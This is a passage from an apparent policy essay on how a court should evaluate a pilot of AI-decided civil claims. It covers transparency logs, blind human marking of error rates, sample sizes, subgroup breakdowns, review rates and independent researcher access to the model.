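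The court should publish an anonymised copy of every ruling, with enough of the evidence for a reader to judge whether the result made sense. It would also need a public log of every change to the model or its instructions. Otherwise a researcher who found that tenants had started losing more often in March could not tell whether the cause was a change in the software or in the claims.

The most important figures would be the error rates for the AI and for human judges on similar claims. Experienced judges could mark a sample of decisions from each without knowing which were the AI's. A second AI should not do the marking, because AI graders' scores differed from people's in the Polish study and the human rights study.

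The pilot would have to be fairly large. If the AI got one claim in ten wrong and judges got one in eight wrong, researchers would need to check roughly 2,500 AI decisions and 2,500 human ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They might need fewer if the AI and the judges decided the same claims. A pilot of 200 claims could reveal a very high error rate, but it couldn't show that the AI was slightly better than a judge.

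The court should break these results down by who won and lost, for example comparing landlords with tenants, companies with individuals, and people who had lawyers with people who didn't. It should do the same for disabled people and those whose first language isn't English, which would mean asking litigants for information they may not want to give. Nobody could draw conclusions about the smaller groups without more cases.

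Besides the figures on how judges handle reviews, the court should report how many people refused an AI decision and how many asked for a review. A low number of reviews could mean that most losers thought they had been treated fairly, or that they had given up. Researchers would have to interview some of the people who lost and didn't ask for a review to find out which. The court should also publish the waiting time for people who chose a judge, so that everyone could see whether the human option was getting worse.

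All of these figures would come from the court service, which would have a reason to want the pilot to succeed. Independent researchers would therefore need access to the AI itself. They should be able to rerun old claims with one detail changed and publish their findings without permission from the supplier or the Ministry of Justice.
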